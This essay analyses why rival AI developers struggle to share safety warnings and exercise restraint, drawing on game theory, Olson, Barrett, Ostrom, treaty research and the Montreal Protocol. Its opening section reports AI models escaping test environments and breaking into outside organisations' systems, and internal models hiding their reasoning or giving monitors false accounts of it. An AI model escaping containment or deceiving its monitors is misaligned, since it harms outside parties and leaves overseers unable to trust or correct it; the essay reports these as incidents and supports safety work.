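# Why coordination among AI developers worldwide is hard for most shared goods

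## What shared goods could AI developers provide together?

Rival AI developers coordinate when they try to provide things that would benefit all of them, such as warnings about accidents, methods for keeping AI models under control, and restraint when the models improve faster than the safeguards. The most important rivals are the frontier developers, which build models at or near the highest capability reached so far. As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models. Meta and SpaceX also train large models in the United States. Chinese companies, including Moonshot, make the best models that anyone can download, which are some months behind the leaders.

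In July 2026 one developer's disclosure helped another find security incidents of its own. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to use. It promised a technical report. Fortune (2026) reported that one of the models was more powerful than anything OpenAI had released. Two days after the announcement, Anthropic began to search the records of 141,006 runs of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents found in the search, the earliest from April, in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed. It urged other developers to run the same search.

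Providing that benefit embarrassed OpenAI. Anthropic commended it for publishing, then listed the differences between the two companies' incidents, most of which made Anthropic look better. Still, OpenAI's decision to publish was probably easier than most such decisions, because a break-in at another company is hard to keep secret.

Deciding whether to warn other developers about a failure is harder when it occurs in an internal model, which a developer has built and may be using but has not released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, some of whom said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it for the people monitoring them. Suppose a developer finds this in its own internal model and works out how to detect it. Warning its rivals could keep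 them from trusting models they shouldn't, but it would also reveal roughly how capable the new model is, alarm customers, and perhaps delay the release. If the developer says nothing, nobody outside the company will know about the problem.

Economists would call a published warning a public good. Such a good is non-rival, meaning one person's use leaves no less for anyone else, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can keep others from using it. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies cooperation between countries, gives star-gazing as an example in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). One person's view of a meteor shower takes nothing from a neighbour's, and when a town dims its lights everyone sees better, including a household that leaves its lamps on. That household is free riding, which means it enjoys a shared good without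 helping to provide it.

A developer's knowledge is excludable at first because the company can keep it secret. Publishing it makes it a public good, while sharing it only with chosen competitors makes it a club good, which is non-rival but closed to outsiders. A developer that never received a safety warning can still cause an accident that harms everyone, including the club's members.

In a collective action problem, each party's best choice for itself leaves all of them worse off than a joint choice would. Governments solve many of these problems at home with taxes and fines. Barrett points out that no world government can do the same to countries, so an agreement between them has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must prefer to keep it even though no outside authority compels it to. AI developers worldwide also lack a common government, although those within a single country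 have one.

### Temptation and fear

Two simple games distinguish the reasons a developer might keep quiet. Suppose developers A and B have each found a dangerous failure in an internal model, and each must choose whether to tell the other. Each cell shows invented results for both developers, with A's first, and higher numbers are better.

The prisoner's dilemma:

| | B tells | B keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
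| **A tells** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A keeps quiet** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B tells, A gets 4 for telling and 5 for keeping quiet, because A then learns from B's failure, gives nothing away and picks up B's nervous customers. If B keeps quiet, A gets 0 for telling and 2 for keeping quiet. A therefore does better by keeping quiet whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both keep quiet and get 2, though each would have got 4 if both had told. A promise doesn't help much, because a developer that believes its rival's promise can get 5 instead of 4 by breaking its own.

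The game becomes a stag hunt if keeping quiet while the other developer discloses its failure is worth 3 instead of 5. The value might fall because the two failures have a common cause that neither developer can find without both accounts, or because customers punish a company they catch hiding something. The name "stag hunt" comes from a story in Rousseau, in which hunters who stay together catch a stag and a hunter who doubts the rest goes off after a hare.

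The stag hunt:

| | B tells | B keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| **A tells** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A keeps quiet** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here A wants to tell if B will. But if A tells alone, it gets 0, because it looks like the only company with unsafe models. If A thinks B will tell with probability *p*, telling is worth 4*p* on average and silence is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. So A should tell when *p* is above two-thirds, and if it puts the chance at 60%, it should stay silent. In the prisoner's dilemma, silence is worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* even when A is certain that B will tell.

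The two games need different remedies. In a stag hunt, which economists call an assurance problem, good evidence about B's intentions can be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, that evidence doesn't remove the temptation to stay silent, so somebody has to change the payoffs. With these numbers, a fine on silence of between 1 and 2 points would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and a fine of more than 2 would make telling the better choice whatever B did.

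It's often unclear whether the parties face a coordination problem or a prisoner's dilemma. Barrett gives the example of eradicating a disease. If a country would gain by eliminating the disease at home once every other country has done so, the countries only need to coordinate. If it wouldn't gain even then, they face a prisoner's dilemma. The goal is the same in both cases, and the last country's costs and benefits determine which problem they face.

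### Barrett's five kinds of global public good

*Why Cooperate?* (Barrett, 2010) examines how institutions can change incentives so that countries supply global public goods. It sorts these goods into five kinds by what their supply depends on. *Friendly AI as a global public good* (Wulfsohn, 2016) reproduces Barrett's table of the five kinds and applies it to AI.

Defence against asteroids is a single best effort good, meaning that one sufficiently large contribution provides it for everyone. Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods gives a rough condition for goods that countries either supply or don't. If the benefit to the country that gains most is greater than the cost, somebody will probably supply the good, and perhaps that country will do it alone. The United States met this condition for polio vaccines. No rich country meets it for vaccines against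 tropical diseases, so the beneficiaries have to pool their money or rely on aid. Anomaly (2009), reviewing *Why Cooperate?*, adds that even a country with enough to gain would prefer that another capable country pay.

Eradicating a disease is a weakest link good, whose level depends on the party that does least. One country that fails to eliminate the disease undoes the work of all the others. Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions are an aggregate effort good, because only the total matters. They suffer from an extra difficulty, which is that when one country cuts more, others may respond by cutting less. The non-use of nuclear weapons is a mutual restraint good, which all parties provide by refraining from something. A shared way of measuring time is a common standard good, and needs only agreement on one way of doing things. (Barrett calls this last kind "coordination".)

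According to Barrett's table, enforcement is not normally hard for single best effort goods, or for common standards once enough parties have joined. It is hard for aggregate effort and mutual restraint, and also for weakest link goods unless the parties need only to coordinate. The number of parties also matters.

### What developers could share

Barrett and Wulfsohn both had countries in mind, and Wulfsohn assumed that governments would lead AI development. Companies must also consider customers, investors and courts, but the five kinds of shared goods still apply to them fairly well. Four of the placements in this table are open to dispute.

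| What developers could share | Kind of good | What a contributor loses | Who can free ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety techniques | Single best effort (contestable) | The cost of the research, and sometimes a clue to building stronger models | Developers that use published methods and fund little safety research |
| Incident and threat reports | Aggregate effort (contestable) | Reputation, customers, legal safety | Developers that read others' reports and file none |
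| Security of model weights | Weakest link (contestable) | Money and researchers' time | Developers with lax security, which save the cost while everyone bears the risk |
| State of internal models and plans | Weakest link (contestable) | Surprise, and hints about which methods work | Developers that study rivals' disclosures and hide their own progress |
| Restraint on speed | Mutual restraint | Revenue and position, if others carry on | Any developer that keeps going |
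| Common reporting formats | Common standard | The cost of changing its own forms | Almost nobody, since a developer that ignores the format loses the use of it |

Wulfsohn groups the technical problems of AI safety with asteroid defence because one laboratory's discovery can serve everyone. This reasoning is sound but incomplete. Wulfsohn's classification considers the problems "in isolation", and he expects a serious attempt at them only if developers are not racing. A method that slows a model down or makes it expensive to run also protects people only where developers adopt it, so the good then looks more like a weakest link.

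Incident reports describe a developer's own failures, and threat reports describe outsiders' attempts to misuse or steal its models. Developers already exchange some of these through industry schemes. A single report can be enough, as OpenAI's was for Anthropic in July. But developers need many reports from many companies to learn how often a type of failure occurs or which safeguards tend to fail, so the table lists these reports under aggregate effort.

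Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model. Barrett's table lists securing nuclear materials as a weakest link good, presumably because a thief can choose the worst-guarded store. Securing weights is only partly similar, because a thief who wants the most capable model has to steal it from the developer that owns it. The leading developers' security therefore matters much more than that of developers further behind. The leaders also have their own reason to guard their weights, which cost them so much to make. Weight security is thus one of the shared goods that developers might provide to a fair extent out of self-interest.

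Public products are a poor guide to a developer's progress. Mills reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold unreleased models far more powerful than those they sell. If the aim of disclosure is to forecast progress, every company's figures help a little, so disclosure is an aggregate effort good. If the aim is reassurance, four developers that disclose will not be reassured while a fifth stays silent. The table is based on the second aim because reassurance would help restraint. In a stag hunt, a developer slows down only if it thinks the others probably will, and it can hardly judge that without knowing what they are building.

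Restraint on speed clearly belongs under mutual restraint, but people dispute whether it is a good for everyone. Anomaly criticises Barrett for stretching the idea of a public good to cover bans on cloning, and asks readers to distinguish outcomes everyone wants from those some moral theory recommends. The criticism applies here. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* that OpenAI doubts the industry has solved its problems well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Anthropic's alignment lead has said publicly that the pace is quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. Yet the insiders who spoke to Mills disagreed: some thought the control problem fixable, and others wanted companies to stop training new models. A developer that believes its own speed is harmless has no reason to count a slowdown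 as a benefit. A developer will see a prisoner's dilemma if it expects the winner to take everything, and a stag hunt if it expects a race to end in disaster for all.

A common reporting format is easier for AI developers to provide than most shared goods. A standard gains value as more parties use it, so few have reason to cheat. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that labels each AI event an incident or a hazard and gives the reason, as in its entry on the Anthropic break-ins, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Developers may still disagree over whose format to adopt, and could end up with different ones, as Europe and North America did with television standards. A poor standard can also persist, and Barrett cites the argument that the QWERTY keyboard is an example.

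### AI safety as a global public good

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) considers how well the theory fits AI safety as a whole. It was written by sixteen researchers from institutions including the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore. The paper argues that markets will tend to supply too little safety because everyone shares the benefits of a safer model while the company that makes it bears the costs. It also distinguishes safe and controllable AI from the resources needed to produce it. Computing power, money and skilled staff are rival and excludable, even though the safety they produce is neither.

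One classification divides shared goods into three kinds: aggregate effort, weakest link and single best effort. It has no separate category for mutual restraint, which is a real gap because so much depends on speed. Standards for safety assessment fall under aggregate effort, since developers might move to places with looser rules. That is a fair objection to treating all standards as easy, because a test that a profitable model might fail is harder to adopt than a common format for reporting test results.

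The paper's most useful contribution concerns the "safety-capability paradox". Some safety work teaches rivals little about building stronger models, and the paper's examples are monitoring tools, testing protocols, incident response plans, and shutdown mechanisms. Other work is hard to separate from capability, including research on alignment (making a model's aims match its developers' intentions) and anything that makes models more reliable. The line is difficult to draw even within the paper, which gives interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as an example of entangled work but later includes interpretability tools among the things that developers could credibly separate. A developer that wants to withhold a technique can often truthfully say that it would help competitors.

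Blomquist and colleagues also warn that calling AI safety a global public good carries two risks. People can now reasonably say that the leading developers and the states behind them are responsible for making AI safe, but the label may spread that responsibility so widely that nobody in particular has to act. Companies might also invest less in safety research if everyone expected them to give the results away. The paper offers no measured instance of either risk, but the first seems hard to dismiss when so few companies build the models in question. Blomquist and colleagues advise matching the remedy to the problem, because an international agreement on something that a single organisation can do alone wastes time. For example, OpenAI published its notice in July and Anthropic searched its own records without needing anyone else's consent.

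## Why do groups fail to provide what all their members want?

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a group won't necessarily try to get something all its members want, even when they are rational and agree completely about the goal. Many social scientists had assumed that it would. Olson began with firms in a competitive industry. All of them would gain from a higher price, and they could get one by producing less. But a small firm that cuts its own output hardly moves the price. It bears the whole cost of the cut and gets a small share of the benefit, so it keeps producing, and so do the others. The same firms would have the same trouble paying for a lobby to ask the government for a tariff.

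Olson used the example of taxation to argue that loyalty and ideology do not make up the difference. A state can appeal to patriotism, and it supplies law and order that everybody needs, yet he wrote that no major state in modern history had been able to support itself through voluntary contributions.

### Group size and the largest stake

Olson thought small groups could sometimes do better, because one member may gain enough to pay for the good alone. Let *V* be the good's value to the whole group, *C* its cost, and *F* the fraction of the value that goes to one member. That member gains from paying the full cost if *FV* is greater than *C*. Suppose a method for detecting dangerous behaviour in AI models would be worth 100 to all developers together and would cost 20 to develop. A developer that got 30% of the value would gain 30 by paying 20, so it would provide the method for everyone.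 If ten developers shared the value equally, each would gain only 10, so none would pay the 20 alone.

Even when one member pays, the group gets too little. That member stops spending when its own share of the added benefit no longer covers the added cost. If its share is 30%, it stops once another dollar would bring the group less than about $3.33, because its own gain would then be less than a dollar. The group as a whole would benefit from more spending until another dollar brought only a dollar in total. The smaller members add nothing, because they already have more of the good than they would have bought themselves. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and suggested that it could help explain why large countries pay so much of the cost of NATO and the United Nations.

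In a very large group, no member has a big enough stake to provide the good alone, and nobody notices whether any one member helps. Olson concluded that such a group needs selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member contributes. Compulsory union membership is one of his main examples. In an intermediate group, nobody would pay the whole cost, but members do notice when one of them stops paying. Such a group may or may not provide the good, because a member may keep contributing for fear that the others will stop if it does.

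The frontier developers look like a group of this middling size, at least when it comes to restraint. But Olson defined "noticeable" by what members know about one another, and he pointed out that an organised group can publicise who has contributed. So five companies that can't see what the others are doing in their laboratories may behave like a much larger group.

Olson's evidence on group size is weaker than his reasoning. He cites a study of a large bank in which the subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members, and those that didn't averaged 14. But an organisation may well choose to give decisions to small committees, so these averages don't show that smallness caused the action. The sociologists Oliver and Marwell also dispute the general rule. In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, they argue that the effect of size depends on whether providing the good takes more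 resources when more people share it. If it doesn't, a larger group should act more often, because it has more resources and is more likely to include a few members with both a strong interest in the good and the means to act. Publishing a safety method takes about the same effort whether five companies read it or fifty, so additional developers could help to provide goods of this kind.

They are less likely to help with goods that rivals can take from one another, a problem Olson also examined. Firms lobbying for a lower tax welcome every ally, since another firm's tax cut costs them nothing. Firms that cut output to raise a price usually need every competitor to join, because one that stays out can expand and take the sales the others gave up. It can also demand most of the gain in return for joining. Developers that share a warning are roughly like the firms lobbying for a lower tax. If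 they slow down together, and customers would move to any company that carried on, they are like the firms trying to raise a price.

### Barrett's self-enforcing agreement

Olson argued that only small groups can cooperate fully, but he never proved it formally. Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, proved it for agreements between countries. In the simplest version of the model, each party either contributes or doesn't. A contribution costs the contributor *c* and gives a benefit *b* to every party, including the contributor. Since *c* is greater than *b*, nobody contributes alone. But the total benefit of each contribution to all the parties is greater than *c*, so they would all be better off if everyone contributed.

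Each party first decides whether to join an agreement. The members then choose whatever is best for them jointly, and Barrett assumes that they keep their word. If there are *k* members, each gets *kb* − *c* when they all contribute and 0 when none does. They therefore contribute only if *kb* is greater than *c*, and the stable size of the agreement is the smallest *k* that meets this condition.

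Suppose there are ten developers, with *b* = 3 and *c* = 10. If there were three members, each would get 9 for a cost of 10, so they wouldn't contribute. If there were four, each would get 12 for the same cost, so they would.

| Number contributing | Each contributor gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 9 | 17 | 27 |
| 10 | 20 | (none left) |

None of the four members will leave. If one did, the other three would lose by continuing to contribute, so they would stop, and the one that left would get 0 instead of 2. A fifth member would leave, because it gets 5 inside the agreement but 12 as an outsider, since the other four would still find it worthwhile to contribute. The agreement therefore settles at four members, who get 2 each, while the six outsiders get 12 each. Under full cooperation, everyone would have got 20.

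All ten developers could sign and threaten to stop contributing if any of them left, but no one would believe the threat. Once one developer had left, the other nine would get 17 each by continuing to contribute and nothing by stopping. They can talk to one another, so they would agree to continue, and a developer thinking of leaving can work this out in advance. In Barrett's pessimistic result, the members do everything they promised, but too few parties become members.

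Agreements attract the most members when they achieve the least. Barrett gives an example in which 150 countries can all sustain an agreement. Each contribution costs the contributor 149 and gives every country 1, so full cooperation leaves each country better off by just 1. Nobody leaves, because a single departure would wipe out that gain. When cooperation would bring large gains, the remaining members have good reason to continue after one leaves, so a country can leave and still benefit from their contributions.

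Now suppose there are only four developers and each contribution still brings 30 in total, so *b* is 7.5. The stable size is two, and each member gets 15 at a cost of 10, for a net gain of 5. Each outsider gets 15, while full cooperation would again have given everyone 20. Half of the developers now contribute, compared with two-fifths when there were ten, but this improvement comes entirely from rounding up to a whole number of developers. With the total benefit fixed, the proportion that contributes is always a little over *c* divided by that total, here a third. The problem disappears only with two developers, because *b* is then 15 and each contributes whatever the other does.

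A field with few leading developers therefore can't rely on its small size to secure shared goods. It would help if one developer gained at least as much from a shared good as it gave up to contribute, like the member with a large stake in Olson's example. For restraint on speed, the model's predictions are probably too optimistic. In the model, outsiders benefit for free without harming the members, whereas a developer that kept going while two rivals slowed down could take their customers and their lead.

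In other respects the model may be too pessimistic for companies. Its parties are identical and can punish an outsider only by contributing less themselves. Barrett notes that a threat of trade sanctions deterred free riding on the treaty that protects the ozone layer. He also warns against applying his results carelessly to firms. If the law allows firms to cooperate, they can sign a contract that a court will enforce, so their agreement doesn't have to be self-enforcing, but if the law forbids it, they may be unable even to negotiate openly.

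### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In the linear model, each contribution does a little good no matter how many others there are. Some dangers instead have a threshold, and fear of crossing it can keep parties in an agreement. If the parties know exactly where the threshold lies, and the others have done exactly their share of what is needed to avoid crossing it, a party that holds back brings the catastrophe on itself as well as on them. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that under these conditions "nature herself enforces an agreement".

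For an experiment in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and put them in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to buy poker chips for the group, up to ten at 10 cents each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid each of the ten members 5 cents. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Students also received a separate €20 that they couldn't spend on chips, so that nobody would lose money overall. Before buying, the students proposed targets for the group and pledged individual amounts, but neither the targets nor the pledges were binding.

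Eight of the ten groups that played this version avoided the loss. In each of the two groups that failed, a single student bought far fewer chips than pledged. All ten groups avoided the loss in a second version, in which the students knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20.

Another twenty groups knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200 chips and that a spinning wheel would set it afterwards. All twenty suffered the loss. They proposed buying more in total than the other groups had, about 167 chips on average. Each member pledged about 16 chips but bought only about 8. Sixteen of the groups bought fewer than 100, so they would have suffered the loss wherever the wheel stopped.

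The prices explain why. If the threshold is 150 and the group is about to reach it exactly, a student who holds back one chip saves €1 and loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip lowers the chance of that loss by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the student who buys it. With the 5 cents that every chip pays each student, the buyer gets back 20 cents. The chip costs €1, so no student gains by buying it, even though it is worth €2 to the ten students together.

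By the same arithmetic, cooperation should fail once the range of possible thresholds is wider than about 16 chips. If the threshold lies between 145 and 155, one chip lowers the risk by ten percentage points and is worth €1.55 to its buyer, more than it costs. If the range is 140 to 160, the chip is worth only 80 cents, less than it costs. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction with 500 students. With the range of 145 to 155, four groups out of ten removed the risk entirely and the other six kept at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. With the range of 140 to 160, all ten groups failed.

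That is a sharp break for such a small change, although the players were students risking a few euros on odds they knew precisely. Newer results are less clear-cut. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell put 750 people in groups of five and gave them ten rounds to reach a target. When the target was around half of everything the group owned, uncertainty about its exact position made no significant difference to contributions. When it was around three-quarters, uncertainty lowered them. Some groups unexpectedly learned halfway through that the target was higher than they had thought, and also got a narrower range for it. They gave more from then on, but their totals were not significantly higher than those of groups that had faced a high and uncertain target from the start. Uncertainty seems to do most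 damage when avoiding the danger takes a large share of a group's resources, and a late warning leaves less time to make up for low early contributions. The paper also cites earlier research finding that people contribute more when there is an uncertain threshold to avoid than when there is none.

AI developers face much more uncertainty than any of these players did. Nobody knows at what level of capability today's safeguards would stop working. A developer that gives up several months of progress can estimate what it loses, but the resulting reduction in risk is unknown and possibly tiny. In the experiments, uncertainty about the size of the loss had no significant effect on the students, while uncertainty about the location of the threshold made cooperation collapse. Better measurements of where the danger begins might therefore do more for cooperation than more vivid accounts of how bad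 a catastrophe would be.

### Ostrom's reply

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom objected to treating people as if they were trapped in these games. Unlike the prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma, whom the police keep apart, fishers and farmers can talk to one another and change the rules under which they share a fishing ground or a canal. Ostrom and her colleagues screened more than 500 case studies of shared resources for ones detailed enough to compare. Among these were 25 irrigation systems that farmers ran themselves, and 18 of them performed well. The pessimistic predictions held up fairly well in one setting, where people didn't know one another and couldn't communicate effectively.

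Ostrom first hoped to find specific rules that led to success, but the rules varied too much from place to place. So in *Governing the Commons* (1990) she described broader features that long-lasting arrangements shared and failed ones lacked. None of these features is fully present among frontier AI developers.

| Feature of lasting arrangements | Do frontier developers have it? |
|---|---|
| Clear membership | Partly. The leaders are easy to name, but newcomers can catch up |
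| Costs in proportion to benefits | Doubtful. The company in the lead gives up most by disclosing or slowing down |
| Members help to make the rules | They could, though most of the people who bear the risk are not members |
| Monitoring by members, or by people who answer to them | Weak for internal models |
| Sanctions that start low and rise with repeated offences | Mostly missing |
| Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | Mostly missing |
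| A government that accepts the members' right to make rules | Uncertain, partly because of competition law |

Graduated sanctions matter because people make mistakes and misread one another. If the penalty for a first offence is small, an honest lapse doesn't end the arrangement, and repeat offenders still face heavier penalties. A developer that catches a rival hiding an incident can criticise it publicly or stop sharing information with it, but has few other options. Monitoring is a harder problem. A fisher can see a neighbour's boat in the wrong place, but a developer can train and use a model for months without any rival knowing.

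The features have held up reasonably well. About two-thirds of the more than 100 studies that Michael Cox and two colleagues reviewed in 2009 supported them. But Ostrom's communities weren't always free of central authority. Barrett points out that one of her best-known examples, an inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, was run by a cooperative that already had jurisdiction under national law. He adds that local groups like these live under a government that could step in, which American and Chinese developers together do not. The communities also had time to learn, often over generations, and could usually survive a bad season, whereas developers may not get a second chance after a serious enough accident.

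### The prospect of future dealings

Fishers who share a bay expect to meet again next year, and this alone can make cooperation worthwhile. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two developers get 4 each if each tells the other about dangerous failures and 2 each if both keep quiet, while one that keeps quiet when the other tells gets 5. Suppose they face this choice every few months and both follow a strategy known as Grim, in which each tells the other about failures until the other keeps quiet, and then never tells again.

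A developer that breaks this arrangement gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round. Let *w* be the weight it gives to each round relative to the one before, which combines its patience with the chance that there will be another round. Its future losses add up to 2*w*/(1 − *w*), which exceeds the gain if *w* is above one-third. That isn't a demanding condition, but it becomes more demanding if the rival takes time to notice. If the developer can break the arrangement for three rounds before its rival finds out, *w* has to be above about 0.69.

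*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) similarly summarises the general result that repetition can sustain cooperation if the parties are patient enough and detect and punish breaches well enough. The paper treats whether AI developers meet these conditions as an open question.

Barrett thinks this result predicts too much cooperation. If the parties are patient enough, Grim can sustain cooperation among any number of them, so it can't explain why countries so often fail to cooperate. Its weakness is that a single breach is punished forever. Everyone would rather start again, and parties that can talk will agree to do so. Ostrom and her colleagues didn't find a single community that used Grim.

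A more believable punishment, called Getting-Even, requires the offender to cooperate for one round while the others don't, after which everyone cooperates again. This works well with two developers, because the wronged one gets 5 during the punishment instead of the usual 4 and so is willing to carry it out. With ten developers and the earlier values of *b* = 3 and *c* = 10, the other nine would each get 3 by punishing the offender and 20 by forgiving it at once, so they forgive and the threat fails. At these values, at most four developers can sustain full cooperation, which is also the size of the stable agreement in the model without repetition.

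Other theorists think repetition can achieve more. *How to cooperate in the emissions game* proposes a strategy of compensation, in which parties that fall short have to make up for it later, and argues that this lets the parties aim for the best joint outcome. The theorists disagree about which punishments the parties would really carry out. On either view, the parties have to be able to see what each has contributed.

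They also have to expect later rounds, and an AI developer may not. Suppose a developer believes that the first company to automate its own research will pull so far ahead that the others can no longer reward or punish it. If it puts the chance of this happening before the next round at three in four, *w* can be at most one-quarter, which is too low for cooperation even when rivals notice a breach immediately. The temptation may also grow. If silence at the right moment could bring a lead worth 20 instead of 5, *w* would have to be above eight-ninths for cooperation to hold. Even a developer that doesn't believe in a decisive lead may think its rival does. It will then expect the rival to keep quiet, and its best reply is to keep quiet too.

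## Which shared goods have countries managed to provide together?

Countries have signed more than 250,000 treaties, but until a few years ago nobody had combined the statistical evidence on whether they work. A team led by Steven Hoffman, a professor of global health and law, spent ten years doing so and published the results in 2022 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, Hoffman explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, his colleague Mathieu Poirier says that only about 82 of those studies gave enough detail for a meta-analysis, which combines many studies into one estimate, and that the team analysed 53 treaties.

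Treaties on trade and finance consistently did what their members intended. For treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security, researchers found no measurable effect in the intended direction, and some results went the opposite way. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman single out the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which studies associate with worse human rights practices and more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic credit, since little happens to them if they don't comply. One of the largest reductions in child labour was associated with a trade treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade.

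The study also compared how treaties hold their members to account. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement through penalties such as fines or expulsion was associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This suggests that openness alone may not be enough to sustain an agreement among AI developers, although transparency under a treaty often consists of governments reporting on themselves.

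Trade treaties worked with or without formal penalties, probably because trading partners can punish each other directly. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* points out that members of the World Trade Organization exchange concessions, so each has concessions it can withdraw. Countries have no comparable stake in whether another country respects human rights. Access to a market is also excludable. A country can close its market to one cheat and keep trading with everyone else, but it can't exclude a cheat from the benefits of a stable climate. The treaties that worked most reliably therefore provide something closer to a club good than a public good.

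### How much the statistics can show

Hoffman's team planned its main comparisons in advance rather than picking the patterns that looked strongest afterwards. The published plan, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, lists policy area, enforcement and the number of countries involved. The bigger problems are in the studies the team had to combine.

These studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour. To compare them, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of how far chance might have thrown the estimate off). For example, two treaties might each improve their outcome by 5%, with a standard error of one percentage point for the first and five for the second. Z would be 5 for the first, which is strong evidence of an effect, and 1 for the second, which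 could easily be due to chance. Z therefore depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. Governments record trade between thousands of pairs of countries every year but have nothing comparable for the treatment of prisoners of war, which may explain some of the gap between trade and the other areas.

Countries also choose which treaties to join. A government that was going to cut pollution anyway loses nothing by signing a treaty that requires the cut, so comparing members like this with non-members will overstate the treaty's effect. The political scientist Jana von Stein made this objection to Beth Simmons's research on a pledge that countries make to the International Monetary Fund. In reply, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) argued that a treaty can both attract the countries most likely to comply and change what they do, and that selection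 explained little of the difference between the two sets of results. Selection can also make a treaty look less effective than it is, as when governments with bad records sign to improve their reputations.

Treaties that provide a true public good are even harder to assess, because non-members benefit too. If a treaty makes a clean technology cheap, non-members will also buy it, and the gap between them and the members will shrink just when the treaty is working best. Once every country has joined, there are no non-members left to compare with the members. Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer (2025) describe six ways in which non-binding goals, such as the pledge to limit global warming to 1.5°C, might change policy. Any that work through public opinion or investors could affect countries that never signed.

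The results on timing complicate the finding about penalties. Effects were largest when measured from a treaty's signing, much smaller when measured from ratification, and absent when measured from the date the treaty took legal force. Poirier and Hoffman think negotiations may change behaviour because they bring officials together and attract attention. But governments may also sign when they have already decided to change, so treaties with penalties could be ones whose members meant to comply anyway. The study is good evidence that a signed treaty is seldom enough, but it provides much weaker evidence about what would be enough.

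### The Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers once used gases called chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators and spray cans. In the 1970s chemists warned that these gases could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Barrett's table, which Wulfsohn reproduces, classifies both protecting the ozone layer and limiting climate change as aggregate effort goods, so the two problems look alike in that respect.

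The United States, Canada and some Nordic countries restricted CFCs early, under pressure from their citizens. Other producers, including Britain, France, Japan and the Soviet Union, resisted. In 1985 governments signed a convention that provided for research and monitoring but required no cuts. That year British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, much larger than anyone had expected. Two years later, in Montreal, governments agreed to halve their production and consumption of CFCs by the end of the century. At regular meetings after that, they changed the cut to a complete phase-out and added other chemicals.

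Agreement was easier because a handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, DuPont, came to support controls once it saw a market for substitutes that it was well placed to sell. The United States also had little reason to free ride. In the late 1980s its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would bring the country about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of about $21 billion. It put the benefit of acting alone at about $1.4 trillion, or about 65 times the cost. These totals depend heavily on how one values lives saved many decades ahead, but acting alone would have been worthwhile even if the estimated benefit was several times too high.

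Countries with less to gain had another reason to join, because members restricted trade with non-members in the controlled chemicals and in products containing them. Suppose that making the cuts leaves a country worse off by 7, and that each member's refusal to trade leaves an outsider worse off by 1. An outsider facing four members loses 4 by staying out and 7 by joining, so it stays out. Once there are eight members, it would lose 8 by staying out, so it joins, and the remaining outsiders then have even more reason to follow. The restrictions therefore draw in such countries only after enough others have joined. To deal with this, the negotiators in Montreal agreed that the treaty would take effect only when at least 11 countries, with two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it.

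Poorer countries objected that they would give up cheap refrigeration to solve a problem they had barely contributed to. In 1990 the members set up a fund to cover those countries' extra costs, and China and India joined within two years. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, the members agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for the fund over the next three years, including $360 million in new contributions.

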